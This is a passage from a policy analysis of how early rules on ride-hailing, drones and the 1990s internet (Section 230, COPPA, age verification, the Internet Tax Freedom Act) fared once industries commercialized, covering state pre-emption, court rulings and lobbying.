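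The standard scenarios formally allow anyone who meets the same conditions to make an approved kind of flight, as the FAA's summary grants did informally. Drone maker DJI had proposed a similar approach during the Part 107 consultation, in which FAA inspectors would routinely approve any operator who met a published standard. The FAA replied that allowing whole categories of flights would require the full rulemaking procedure. The EU twice postponed the date by which new drones needed a label showing their risk class, finally to January 2024, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

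## Local ride-hailing and drone rules overridden by higher levels of government

The FAA loosened its own drone ban, but a city can lose a rule that its council still supports. American cities get their powers from their states, so a state legislature can cancel a city's rule or bar every city in the state from regulating a subject. A firm that can't persuade the city can try the state, a tactic political scientists call venue shifting. This tactic weakens the best argument for writing rules early, which is that removing a rule is harder than blocking one, because the firm no longer has to change the minds of the people who wrote the rule.

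Some local drone rules better fit the definition of rules written before commercialization, since cities began adopting them in 2013, a year before the FAA approved the first commercial flights. The taxi laws that ride-hailing firms met and the bans that cities passed in the months after Uber and Lyft arrived were not strictly pre-commercial. The ride-hailing cases are still useful because they cover many cities that faced the same two companies at about the same time.

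### Entering first and changing the law later

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 by connecting passengers with licensed limousine drivers. In 2012 it launched UberX, which let people carry passengers in their own cars without a professional licence. Most cities required taxi drivers to have one, and cities often limited the number of taxis, set fares, and required fingerprint checks and commercial insurance. Uber and Lyft argued that these rules did not apply to them because they were technology companies that matched drivers with riders.

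*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) uses Uber as its main example of a company for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company enters a market where its service is illegal or the law is unclear, and tries to grow so quickly that a ban would anger many voters. If regulators act anyway, it asks its users to complain, and its lobbyists offer politicians a law that would settle the matter. Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop operating in San Francisco, its first city. In 2014 the New York attorney general's office told a court that Lyft had launched in New York despite warnings from three agencies.

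Uber expanded faster than city councils could act. *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition* (Paik, Kang and Seamans, 2019) covers 208 of Uber's American markets, 90% of which the company entered between the summers of 2013 and 2015. A launch team usually spent about eight weeks in a city, though one spent only four days. Uber did not normally ask the local government for permission first. One regional manager told the researchers in December 2014 that Uber expected hostility from taxi companies and regulators everywhere, so local politics no longer affected where it went.

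To grow, Uber at one point cut fares by 25% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and made up the difference to its drivers. This subsidy is hard to justify as ordinary business, but it also won political support. It was a sunk investment of the kind that Coate and Morris describe.

Uber used that support in Virginia. When the state's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop, Uber sent its customers there the contact details of the official responsible. Hundreds of them wrote to the official, who spent the weekend answering. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce a law is as good for such a company as an amendment to it.

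### California's new category

The companies still wanted laws that made them legal, and California provided the first model. Cities there regulated taxis, but a state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, regulated limousines. In November 2012 the commission fined Uber, Lyft and their rival Sidecar $20,000 each for operating without permits. It soon agreed to let Uber and Lyft continue while it wrote rules, and in September 2013 it created a new category, the "transportation network company". These companies had to get a state permit, check drivers' criminal records, train drivers, inspect cars and carry $1 million of insurance per incident. Their drivers did not need taxi licences, and cities could not limit their numbers.

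The commission had decided that a ride booked through an app was more like a limousine ride than a taxi ride. Without a vote in the legislature, that decision took the authority to regulate these rides away from the cities.

Colorado passed the first state statute on ride-hailing in June 2014. Most states that followed used California's term for the companies and struck a similar bargain. The companies accepted a state licence, some form of background check and an insurance requirement, and in return they had to deal with one set of rules instead of dozens. In March 2015 they agreed with car insurers on a standard insurance model, which settled one of the main disputes before many legislatures had voted.

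By January 2018, 41 states had taken some or all power over ride-hailing away from local governments, according to *Uber State Interference* (2018), a critical report from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. The free-market R Street Institute (2018) thought that the state laws, which the ride-hailing companies had wanted, had "calcified their business model" by regulating the companies as they then operated instead of as they might operate later.

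### Austin

Uber and Lyft began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in mid-2014, in breach of the city's rules. In October the council legalised them temporarily. In December 2015 a newly elected council decided to require fingerprint checks for drivers, phased in by February 2017.

Ride-hailing companies disliked the fingerprinting rule, which already applied to taxi drivers, more than any other. Paik and colleagues learned why from interviews. A new driver had to make an appointment with the police, and the results could take four to eight weeks. Uber's private contractor checked a driver in two to four days, although it could not report certain records more than seven years old. Many drivers work only a few hours a week and may not bother if they have to wait two months. With fewer drivers, passengers wait longer and some leave too.

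Uber and Lyft backed a petition to replace the Austin council's ordinance with one they preferred. It gathered about 65,000 signatures, well over the 20,000 needed to force a vote, which was held in May 2016. The companies spent more than $8 million on the campaign, but 56% of voters sided with the council. Two days later both companies stopped operating in the city.

Smaller services that fingerprinted their drivers moved in, including RideAustin, a local non-profit. Uber had also been operating in Houston under a fingerprint rule. The requirement was therefore expensive for the companies but possible to meet, and they left Austin partly to show other cities that a similar rule would mean losing their service.

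The companies then sought a state law. In May 2017 Texas adopted House Bill 100, which put the state in charge of regulating ride-hailing, voided the local rules and required yearly criminal-record checks but not fingerprinting. A company needed only one licence, which cost $5,000 a year. Uber and Lyft returned to Austin on the day the governor signed the bill.

Austin's fingerprint rule lasted seventeen months. At the base rate of 4.5% a year, only about one rule in sixteen would have changed that soon. The companies that campaigned against the rule also left over it and lobbied for the law that ended it. The 2016 vote didn't protect the rule. The long-lived referendum policies that Freitas-Groff studied were state policies, and a state legislature has only Congress and the courts above it.

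Party politics probably made the Texas legislature more willing to act, since Austin is heavily Democratic and Republicans controlled the state. Voters in Denton, another Texas city, banned fracking in November 2014, and the state overturned the ban six months later. *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries’ Venue Shifting* (Yue and Wang, 2023) uses Denton to illustrate its argument that politicians tend to see their opponents' local rules as extreme and pay less attention to the merits. In 2023 Texas went much further and barred cities from regulating in whole areas of law. Governing's *Texas’ ‘Death Star’ Law Is Expanding Again* reported in June 2026 that lawmakers were advancing new limits.

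### How many cities banned ride-hailing, and how fast states acted

Paik and colleagues could match 174 of Uber's markets to a particular city government. Of these cities, 62 (36%) banned ride-hailing shortly after Uber arrived. They counted a city as banning the service if it fined drivers, sued or sent orders to stop, or if a company left after the city announced rules that the company called too onerous. The figure therefore depends partly on the companies' decisions, since a city with strict rules that Uber accepted would not count.

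Cities with long-serving mayors were more likely to ban the service. Each extra term the mayor had won raised the probability by about four percentage points in an otherwise average city. Paik and colleagues think a mayor who wins easily has less need to please the public and has had longer to form ties with local taxi companies. They expected the effect to be weaker in large cities, where critics organise more easily, and in cities with high unemployment, where people want the work. The results broadly supported both predictions. Bans were also more common where taxi companies had higher average revenue.

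This evidence suggests that many of the bans protected an established local industry, whatever their effect on safety. The theory discussed earlier predicts that restrictions with such backers will last. But taxi companies had influence in city governments, and the decision moved to state governments. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025) studied state ride-hailing laws from 2012 to 2019 and found that ride-hailing companies employed, on average, about three times as large a share of a state's registered lobbyists as taxi companies did. Uber alone had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. Uber and Lyft together had about 90% of the market, which fits the prediction that concentrated industries lobby harder.

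Deerfield and Elert (2023), in *Entrepreneurship and Regulatory Voids*, measured how long each state took to legalise ride-hailing after companies had launched it locally, often illegally. They used survival analysis, the method behind the hazard rates for laws in general, but here the event was the passage of a state law. States with greater regulatory freedom, meaning fewer restrictions on business in general, legalised sooner. A state's general approach to regulation, as well as lobbying, therefore affected how quickly it legalised.

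In data from Wen and colleagues, the average state had a ride-hailing law in 55% of the years from 2012 to 2019, or about 4.4 years out of eight. This suggests that states legalised ride-hailing in roughly 2015 or 2016 on average. That was three or four years after UberX began and only a year or two after it reached most cities, which is unusually fast for legislatures.

Pre-emption also ends many rules at once. The base-rate calculations treated each rule as failing independently, but a single vote in Texas removed the rules of Austin, Houston and every other city in the state. Adopting a restriction in fifty cities in one state therefore protects it much less than fifty independent rules would. Adopting it in several states is safer, as long as Congress does not pre-empt the states.

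### Asking the users for help

Uber's appeals to its customers look like the most effective part of the strategy. Wen and colleagues recorded whether the companies had asked users to sign a petition to the state government in a given year, and found that the state was more than four times as likely to legalise ride-hailing where they had.

The resulting laws were also stricter. Wen and colleagues scored each state on four safety rules that taxi companies wanted and ride-hailing companies opposed: high insurance, fingerprinting, commercial licences and regular independent inspections. States where the ride-hailing companies had called on their users scored more than 75% higher than similar states where they had not. Conventional lobbying was also associated with faster legalisation, but with scores about 20% lower. No state adopted all four rules.

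One possible reason is that customers don't want exactly what the company wants. A rider may want Uber to be legal but also want thorough background checks for its drivers. The extra strictness appeared only where the petition let people write their own message to legislators. Uber may have reached the same conclusion, since it ran the most petitions in 2015 and far fewer afterward, while it continued to hire lobbyists.

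Companies choose where to run petitions, and they may pick states where the fight is already intense. To allow for this, the researchers used protests by hosts of Airbnb, the home-rental company, to predict where Uber would call on its users. Airbnb faced similar bans in similar places but lobbied for different bills. The researchers concede that results in the two industries may still be connected, and they make no causal claim.

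### Local drone bans

Yue and Wang counted 797 local drone bans in 27 states from 2013 to 2019. Most covered only certain places, such as parks, schools, roads or public events, but a few cities, including New York and Berkeley, banned drones completely. When a county adopted a ban, they counted every town in it, so there were fewer than 797 separate decisions.

By 2019, 16 states had passed laws limiting local power over drones. Utah's 2017 law forbade local rules on private drone use. Florida's law from the same year stopped cities from regulating drone flights but let them keep ordinances against nuisance, voyeurism and reckless behaviour. Of the cities with bans, 20.45% lost at least part of their authority.

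Drone trade associations hired more lobbyists in states with more local bans. They hired even more where the state was more Republican than the places with bans, where it had already overridden local rules on e-cigarettes or the sharing economy, and where their members had seen such lobbying succeed in other states. This suggests that one industry's victory makes it easier for the next industry to win, because other firms learn which legislatures will help. Yue told Columbia Business School that a new industry can use the overlap between levels of government to "choose a regulator that they deem would be more favorable".

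The one-fifth figure is within the range that ordinary turnover would produce. At the base rate for federal programmes, between a tenth and a quarter of rules would change within two to six years, and most of the drone bans were about that old. But the cause here was different, because the cities had not changed their minds.

Drone users could also challenge city rules in federal court. In 2017 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck down parts of a Newton ordinance that required owners to register with the city and get permission to fly low over property, ruling that they conflicted with the FAA's control of the airspace. The decision did not end all local drone rules, because privacy, land use and trespass mostly remain local or state matters.

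### Why ride-hailing won more often than fracking

By 2020, according to Yue and Wang, more than 90% of states had laws that nullified local ride-hailing rules, but only 13% of the states with fracking had nullified local limits on it. The rates differed even though both industries grew quickly in the same years and the oil and gas industry was skilled at lobbying.

Yue and Wang attribute the gap between ride-hailing and fracking mainly to popularity. Passengers and drivers supported ride-hailing, and the public saw taxi companies as a privileged interest. Environmental groups campaigned hard against fracking, and films such as *Gasland* turned opinion against it. Drones fall between the two industries in both state preemption and popularity. Sixteen states, about a third of the total, preempt local drone rules, and 54% of Americans in a 2017 Pew survey disapproved of drone flights near homes.

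Three cases are not enough to test the explanation, and there are other possible explanations. Ride-hailing passengers live in nearly every legislator's district, but gas wells bring noise and traffic to a few places, whose representatives will fight for them. Opponents of fracking also had organisations that worked in state capitals, which taxi companies mostly lacked.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. A fracking company already had a state permit, so it often needed no new law. The supreme courts of Ohio in 2015 and Colorado in 2016 struck down local fracking restrictions under existing state laws, so cities lost more often than the 13% suggests, though New York's highest court upheld town bans in 2014. Ride-hailing companies needed a state law just to become clearly legal, and it was easy to add a clause barring cities from regulating them. Popularity probably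 explains much, but not all, of the gap.

### Where the strategy failed

Events in Portland, Oregon, began much as they had in Austin. Uber launched there without permission in December 2014 and collected more than 7,000 signatures of support in four hours. It later agreed to suspend service while the city wrote rules, according to Mobility Lab, a transport research group. Ride-hailing companies then sought a state law to replace the city's rules. While the legislature was considering the bill in 2017, the press revealed that Uber had used software called Greyball to show false information to officials who were trying to catch its drivers. The scandal helped defeat the bill, which left Portland's rules in place.

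New York City's restriction on ride-hailing came late but remained in place. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a "de Blasio" feature to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every car, and customers sent city hall over 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped that plan. The next year, Barry and Pollman called the outcome a victory "at least for the time being".

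Three years later, in August 2018, New York's city council halted most new licences for ride-hailing vehicles, and in December the city's taxi commission set a minimum pay rate of about $17 an hour after expenses. The number of for-hire vehicles had grown from roughly 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000, and the suicides of several drivers had drawn attention to drivers' debts and falling pay. Growth had made Uber too big to ban, but it had also created a large group of drivers with their own interests, and those who already had licences gained from a limit on new competitors.

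New York City also did not face a hostile state legislature. When the state legalised ride-hailing elsewhere in 2017, it left the city's own system in place. The city has kept the limit, with exceptions for wheelchair-accessible cars and, for a short time, electric ones.

In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice left each member country free to regulate Uber as it chose. A Barcelona taxi association had sued Uber over a service that used unlicensed drivers. The court held that Uber provided a transport service, because it set the maximum fare and had decisive influence over the conditions in which drivers worked. If Uber had been only an online intermediary, EU law would have limited what national governments could demand of it. Uber stayed in much of Europe by adapting to the rules and using licensed drivers.

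European governments made different choices about Uber. Thelen's *Regulating Uber* compares the United States, Germany and Sweden and finds that Uber started a different argument in each country, which drew in different groups. The American dispute was mostly about consumers and competition, which favoured the company. In Germany, taxi associations found allies who cared about public transport and enforcing existing law, and Uber's unlicensed service did not survive.

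### Driver status in California

California's dispute over drivers took place at state level, so the companies had no friendlier legislature to appeal to and went to voters instead. In 2019 the legislature passed a law known as AB5, which treats workers as employees unless the company shows, among other things, that their work is outside its usual business. That would have entitled drivers to a minimum wage, overtime and sick pay. Uber and Lyft didn't reclassify them, and the state sued.

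In November 2020 about 59% of California voters approved Proposition 22, after Uber, Lyft and other app companies had spent around $200 million supporting it. It made drivers independent contractors but gave them some benefits, including guaranteed earnings for time spent on trips. The legislature could amend it only with a seven-eighths majority.

A union and several drivers challenged Proposition 22. They argued that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work, so a ballot measure could not exclude drivers from it. A trial judge agreed in 2021, an appeals court mostly reversed the decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024, reasoning that voters share the legislature's power to make law. AB5 remains in force for many other jobs, but it hardly ever applied to the drivers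 at the centre of the debate.

### What governments have tightened since

The state laws of the 2010s made ride-hailing legal, and few politicians now propose to ban it. Companies such as Uber, Lyft and Didi provided more than 28 billion trips in 2024, according to the review article *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*. In the United States in 2022, people took nearly eight times as many trips by ride-hailing as by taxi or limousine. The new disputes are about pay, safety and liability.

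Massachusetts now guarantees drivers $32.50 an hour. Curtis (2026) expects this rate to ruin the business there, in *Massachusetts Is on Track to Destroy Rideshare*, a column on a conservative news site. New York City passed a law limiting ride-hailing companies' power to drop drivers, and Uber and Lyft sued to block it in June 2026, saying it would force them to keep bad drivers who endanger the public (Reuters, *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law*, 2026).

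In 2025, California gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise and, in the same deal, sharply cut the insurance that companies must carry for passengers hurt by uninsured drivers. The cut weakened a requirement that the companies had originally accepted in return for becoming legal. A consumer group alleges that Uber misled lawmakers before they passed the insurance bill, according to CalMatters' *Uber passed an insurance law in California* (2026).

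Uber and Lyft, which had used state law to override city rules, have also begun asking Congress to override the states, as AI companies have done. In May 2026 a House committee added an amendment to a large transport bill that would limit when ride-hailing companies are liable for harm done by their drivers. *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (Short, 2026) reports that the two companies were lobbying for this protection. The amendment would also pre-empt a new safety law in Colorado, according to *Federal Measure Could Undermine State Rideshare Safety Laws* (Wilson, 2026). More than 275 women in state legislatures wrote to the Speaker of the House to oppose it. The companies had reason to want the protection, because by then a federal jury had ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to an Arizona passenger who said her driver had raped her, and another had found Uber liable for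 a sexual assault in North Carolina.

| Rule | Adopted | Commercial arrival | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City taxi laws, as applied to ride-hailing | Before 2010 | 2012, UberX | Overridden in most states |
| California's ride-hailing category | 2013 | 2012, UberX | In force; state cut insurance demands in 2025 |
| Local drone bans | From 2013 | 2014, first FAA exemptions | About a fifth of the cities had lost some authority by 2019 |
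| Austin's fingerprint rule | 2015 | 2014, Uber and Lyft in Austin | Cancelled by Texas in 2017 |
| New York City's licence limit | 2018 | 2011, Uber in New York | Kept, with exceptions |
| California's AB5, as applied to drivers | 2019 | 2012, UberX | Overridden by voters in 2020 |

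## Internet laws struck down by courts or defended by the firms they protect

A court can strike down a legislature's rule even if no politician has changed sides. The U.S. Congress passed five internet laws within three years in the 1990s, and their fates were very different. Two were in the Telecommunications Act of February 1996: a ban on showing children indecent material online, and Section 230, the liability shield for websites. The other three were in a spending act that President Clinton signed on 21 October 1998: a second ban on material harmful to children, a temporary ban on taxing internet access, and a children's privacy law.

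The internet was already commercial by then. In April 1995 the US government retired its main long-distance network and left the traffic to commercial operators. About 40 million people were online by 1996, and the government expected 200 million by 1999. The five laws therefore came slightly too late to be strictly pre-commercial, but years before the big social networks and video sites that cause most of the arguments about these laws today.

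### The Communications Decency Act

The 1996 ban, part of the Communications Decency Act, began as an amendment by Senator James Exon of Nebraska. It made it a crime to knowingly send an "indecent" message to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material where someone under 18 could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. Publishers had a defence if they checked ages with a credit card or an adult identification number, or took other effective steps to keep children out. The Senate passed the ban without a hearing, and Senator Patrick Leahy complained that it had gone in "willy-nilly".

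Twenty plaintiffs, mostly civil liberties and publishing groups, sued as soon as Clinton signed the Act. A second group of 27 followed, including America Online, Apple and Microsoft. A judge suspended part of the ban within a week, a three-judge panel suspended the rest that June, and the government lost its appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

The US First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, but courts had allowed tighter rules for some media than for others. To defend its limits on internet speech, the government relied on a 1978 case about a radio station's afternoon broadcast of a monologue full of swear words. The Supreme Court replied that broadcasting was different because the government had supervised it for decades, frequencies were scarce, and listeners could come across a programme without warning. On the internet,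 anyone could publish cheaply, and users had to look for what they saw.

The other problem was that usually nobody could tell how old an internet user was. Credit card checks worked for pornographers who charged for access, but most free sites could not afford them, and there was no reliable method for e-mail or chat rooms. If people in a 100-person chat group knew that one member was a minor, any of them could be guilty of a crime for making an indecent remark to the group. The law therefore also limited what adults could say to each other. The Court expected filtering software on home computers to protect children while restricting adults' speech less. It cut the words "or indecent" from one provision, leaving a ban on sending children obscene messages, and voided the other provision.

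Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with much of this but thought the problem might be temporary. She saw the law as an attempt to create "adult zones" like those around bars and strip clubs, which the Constitution allows if adults can still get in. Some websites had begun to ask visitors for an adult identification number, and the technology was just becoming feasible for chat rooms. She thought the prospects for zoning the internet were promising but accepted that the Court had to judge the law by the internet as it was in 1997.

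Early restrictions are especially vulnerable to this kind of review because a court judges them against the tools of the day, and the tools for obeying them may not exist yet. The government argued that publishers could label indecent pages so that software would block them, but it admitted that nobody had written the software, and the Supreme Court refused to rely on the proposal.

### The Child Online Protection Act

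In 1998 Congress tried again with a much narrower ban. The Child Online Protection Act applied only to commercial material on the web that was "harmful to minors" under 17, a definition adapted from one the Supreme Court had accepted for magazines in 1968. Age checks were again a defence. The challengers sued the day after Clinton signed the law.

The case lasted ten years. EPIC, a privacy group whose lawyers helped to bring it, kept a record of the rulings.

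| Date | Court | Ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1999 | District court | Blocked the law, because age checks would put adults off lawful speech and cost publishers too much |
| June 2000 | Appeals court | Kept the block, because every web publisher would have to meet the standards of the strictest community |
| May 2002 | Supreme Court | Asked the appeals court to consider wider grounds, and left the block in place |
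| March 2003 | Appeals court | Found the law unconstitutional again |
| June 2004 | Supreme Court | Kept the block by five votes to four and sent the case back for trial |
| March 2007 | District court | Made the block permanent |
| July 2008 | Appeals court | Upheld the permanent block |
| January 2009 | Supreme Court | Declined to hear the government's last appeal |

The most important ruling was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). The majority thought the government would probably fail to show that the Child Online Protection Act was better than blocking and filtering software, which parents can turn off for themselves and which also works on foreign sites. It wanted a trial partly because the lower court's factual findings were five years old, and Congress had since passed other laws that might protect children with less effect on adults. According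 to JURIST's *Child Online Protection Act dead after high court declines to hear DOJ* (2009), the government never enforced the Act. Congress had more success with a 2000 law that required filters instead of forbidding speech. Schools and libraries had to install them to receive federal internet subsidies, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2003.

How easily a rule can be restored depends on why a court annulled it. Congress restored the drone registration rule seven months after a court annulled it, because the rule had conflicted only with a statute, which Congress could change. Congress can't override a constitutional ruling by passing a statute. After *Reno*, a ban on indecent material online could return only if the judges changed their minds or lawmakers found a version they would accept, and that took 28 years.

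### How age checks came back

In 2023 Texas passed a law requiring commercial websites to verify that their visitors are adults if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Justice Clarence Thomas, the only member of the 1997 Court still serving, wrote the opinion. He had voted against the federal bans in 1997 and 2004.

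Thomas's explanation was partly about technology. By 2025, 95% of American teenagers had access to a smartphone, and other industries with age limits were already checking ages online. According to the ABA Journal, he also wrote that a website operator, unlike a shop assistant, can't look at customers and guess how old they are. That limitation had counted against the law in 1997, when there was no cheap way to check ages online.

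The Texas law also differed in form. It required age checks, whereas the federal statutes made publishing a crime and offered the checks only as a defence. The majority concluded that the federal statutes had in effect banned speech among adults and that the Texas law only burdened it.

The Court also applied an easier test to the Texas law. In the earlier cases it had used strict scrutiny, which requires a government to use the least restrictive means of reaching its goal. For Texas it used intermediate scrutiny, which only forbids burdening substantially more speech than necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the majority accepted that filtering software might work equally well or better. In 2004 that possibility had been enough for the Court to keep a law blocked.

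It is hard to tell how much of the reversal was due to technology and how much to the judges. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, counted four earlier cases in which the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws, and Eidelman, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, points out that some of them involved the identical question. But Kagan also thought the Texas law might well survive strict scrutiny. If she was right, better age checks could have revived the restriction even without a new legal standard.

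The opponents had also changed since 1996, when the plaintiffs included some of the country's largest computer and online companies. Texas was sued by a trade association for the adult industry, several pornography companies and a performer. The one-third threshold spared most general websites, so the richest internet firms had little reason to join the case. A narrow scope didn't save the 1998 Act, but it probably leaves a restriction with weaker opponents.

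More than 20 states have passed similar laws. It is less clear whether the ruling will also help states that want to keep children off social media. According to *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, the effect will probably be limited because sexual material is the only kind of speech that the Constitution protects for adults but not for children.

### Section 230

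Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 to replace the indecency ban. They were among the House members who thought that parents could already child-proof a computer with software and that Exon's approach would lead to a flood of lawsuits. House and Senate negotiators put both provisions in the final Act.

Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 ruling by a New York judge that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, which did not moderate, had won a similar case in 1991, so a service that tried to remove abuse was taking a legal risk. Section 230 says that nobody may treat a service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. Its protections have never covered federal crimes or copyright.

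The scope of Section 230 was uncertain until *Zeran v. America Online* in November 1997. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, somebody posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. At the worst point, Zeran received an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained, but new advertisements kept appearing. He argued that Section 230 protected a service only until somebody told it about a harmful post, since bookshops and newsstands can be liable for defamatory material once they know about it.

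A federal appeals court disagreed. It held that distributing a post was a form of publishing it, so the shield still applied after a complaint. The judges worried that services would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint, because investigating would cost more. Other courts followed this reading for two decades. YouTube, Facebook and many smaller sites built their businesses around it, as the theory of sunk investment predicts.

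Congress has narrowed websites' immunity under Section 230 once, in 2018. Courts had ruled that Backpage, a classified advertising site, was immune from suits by girls whom traffickers had sold through its pages. The resulting law, FOSTA, let victims sue and states prosecute websites involved in sex trafficking. The Senate passed it by 97 votes to 2. The industry was not united against the change. Its main trade association had opposed the bill but endorsed a revised version in November 2017, and Facebook supported it. The exception was narrow, and by 2021 federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

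Broader attempts to change Section 230 have so far failed. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the annual defence bill partly because it did not repeal the section, and Congress overrode the veto. In December 2025 senators from both parties, led by Lindsey Graham and Richard Durbin, introduced a bill that would repeal the section two years after the bill became law. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it. Democrats have generally wanted websites to remove more harmful material and Republicans have wanted them to remove less, so they agree that the law is bad but not on what should replace it.

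A smaller change has better prospects. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that an amendment to the Senate's defence bill would let more victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated it. Like the 2018 law, it covers a subject on which few companies want to be seen lobbying. But a right to sue may do little for users who have already agreed to private arbitration. Josh Hawley and Durbin introduced a separate bill in November 2026 to stop firms such as the gaming platform Roblox from using arbitration clauses against children harmed online.

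Courts have done more than Congress to weaken Section 230. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents sue Snapchat over a feature that displayed a user's speed, because their complaint was about the app's design and not a user's post. In August 2026 it ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued, and it let thousands of suits against social media companies go ahead. The difference mostly affects when a company can appeal. A company that is immune can usually appeal at once if a judge refuses to dismiss a case, but a company with only a defence normally has to wait until the case ends. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230*, argues that the whole value of the law was getting bad cases dismissed early. The blog he writes for, Techdirt, has long defended Section 230, but he is right that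 small sites can rarely afford a long case, even if they would win it.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 placed a three-year ban on new state and local taxes on internet access, and on taxes that treated online trade worse than other trade. States that already taxed access could continue. The law did not exempt online shops from ordinary sales tax, though people often thought it did.

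Congress renewed the ban in 2001, let it lapse for thirteen months from November 2003, and restored it retroactively. In 2007 it extended the ban for seven years, then passed several short extensions, mostly in spending bills. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent. The older state taxes had to end by July 2020.

A three-year ban on taxing internet access, meant to help a new industry, became permanent when that industry was one of the richest in the country. Access providers lobbied for each renewal and had an easy case, because hardly any politician wanted to vote for a tax on internet bills. State and local governments, which lost the revenue, were the main opponents, and the renewal deadlines gave them some leverage. Senators who wanted to let states collect sales tax from out-of-state online shops tried for years to tie that change to the ban, and finally let the permanent ban pass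 in return for a promise of a separate vote.

The renewals also kept the law up to date. The original wording left room for states to tax broadband over telephone lines as a telephone service, but not cable broadband, and Congress closed that gap in 2004. Without a renewal deadline, it might well not have changed the wording.

### Children's privacy

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a restriction that lasted. It requires websites aimed at children under 13, and other sites whose operators know a user is under 13, to get verifiable parental consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rules.

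Congress had better evidence for this law than for the indecency ban. In 1998, the FTC surveyed children's websites and found that 89% collected personal information from children, while fewer than one in ten gave parents any control over it. An early proposal covered children up to 16, but the limit fell to 13 after online businesses and civil liberties groups objected.

The FTC's first rule took effect in 2000, and the agency has extended it twice. In 2013 it added photographs, location data and the tracking codes that advertisers use to follow people between sites. In 2025 it added biometric data such as fingerprints, limited how long companies may keep children's information, and required separate consent before they share it with others for purposes such as targeted advertising. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the 2025 changes. The penalties have grown. Google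 paid $170 million in 2019 over YouTube, and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $275 million in 2022.

A general website can easily comply with the law by banning children under 13 in its terms of service and not seriously asking users their age. Many children lie about their age. The law has therefore reached dedicated children's sites much better than the large platforms where children spend their time.

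Congress is considering further restrictions. In June 2026 the House passed a package on safety and privacy for children and teenagers, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) described a competing Senate measure as an obstacle. Senators objected that the package had too few ways to hold technology companies accountable, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee has since advanced four proposals of its own, on addictive design and chatbots.

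### Did the laws that favoured the industry last longer?

| Rule | Adopted | Commercial arrival | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communications Decency Act, indecency ban | 1996 | 1995, commercial internet | Struck down in 1997 |
| Section 230 | 1996 | 1995 | In force; Congress added an exception in 2018 and courts have narrowed it |
| Child Online Protection Act | 1998 | 1995 | Blocked before it took effect; permanently since 2007 |
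| Internet Tax Freedom Act | 1998 | 1995 | Permanent since 2016 |
| COPPA | 1998 | 1995 | In force; extended in 2013 and 2025 |
| Texas age-verification law | 2023 | 1995 | In force; upheld in 2025 |

Of the five laws from the 1990s, both that favoured the industry are still in force, but only one of the three that restricted it is. This fits the theory that laws last when the firms they benefit defend them, but the First Amendment explains the failures better. The two restrictions that courts struck down limited speech, while the one that survived mainly limits data collection. Internet firms helped to challenge the first law struck down, but civil liberties groups had already sued and would probably have won without them. When the legal test became easier to meet in 2025, a restriction on speech survived even though the internet industry was far larger than in 1997.

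Legislative inertia could explain why Section 230 has lasted, since it stays in force as long as Congress can't agree. At the usual rate of ending federal programmes, about three-quarters would survive 30 years, so its age alone proves little. Inertia can't explain the survival of the tax ban in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which would have expired if Congress had done nothing. The ban is therefore better evidence that an industry's support keeps a rule alive, though the popularity of low taxes also helped.

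A rule may also last because it is useful. Section 230 protects large platforms, but also newspapers with comment sections, Wikipedia and ordinary people who forward an e-mail. Usefulness and self-interest are hard to separate, because the people who find the law useful are the ones who defend it. Recent court decisions are weak evidence that usefulness matters, since courts have narrowed the law's protection most in cases about product design, which have little to do with the moderation problem that Cox and Wyden were trying to solve.

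COPPA does not fit the theory well. It benefits children and their parents, who have no money at stake, and it restricts an industry that became enormous, yet the FTC kept tightening the COPPA rules. One reason may be that most large firms could avoid the law's costs by formally excluding young children. COPPA also bars states from imposing inconsistent requirements, which gives companies that operate nationally a reason to prefer it to fifty different state laws.

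## Rules made obsolete when the market adopted a different design

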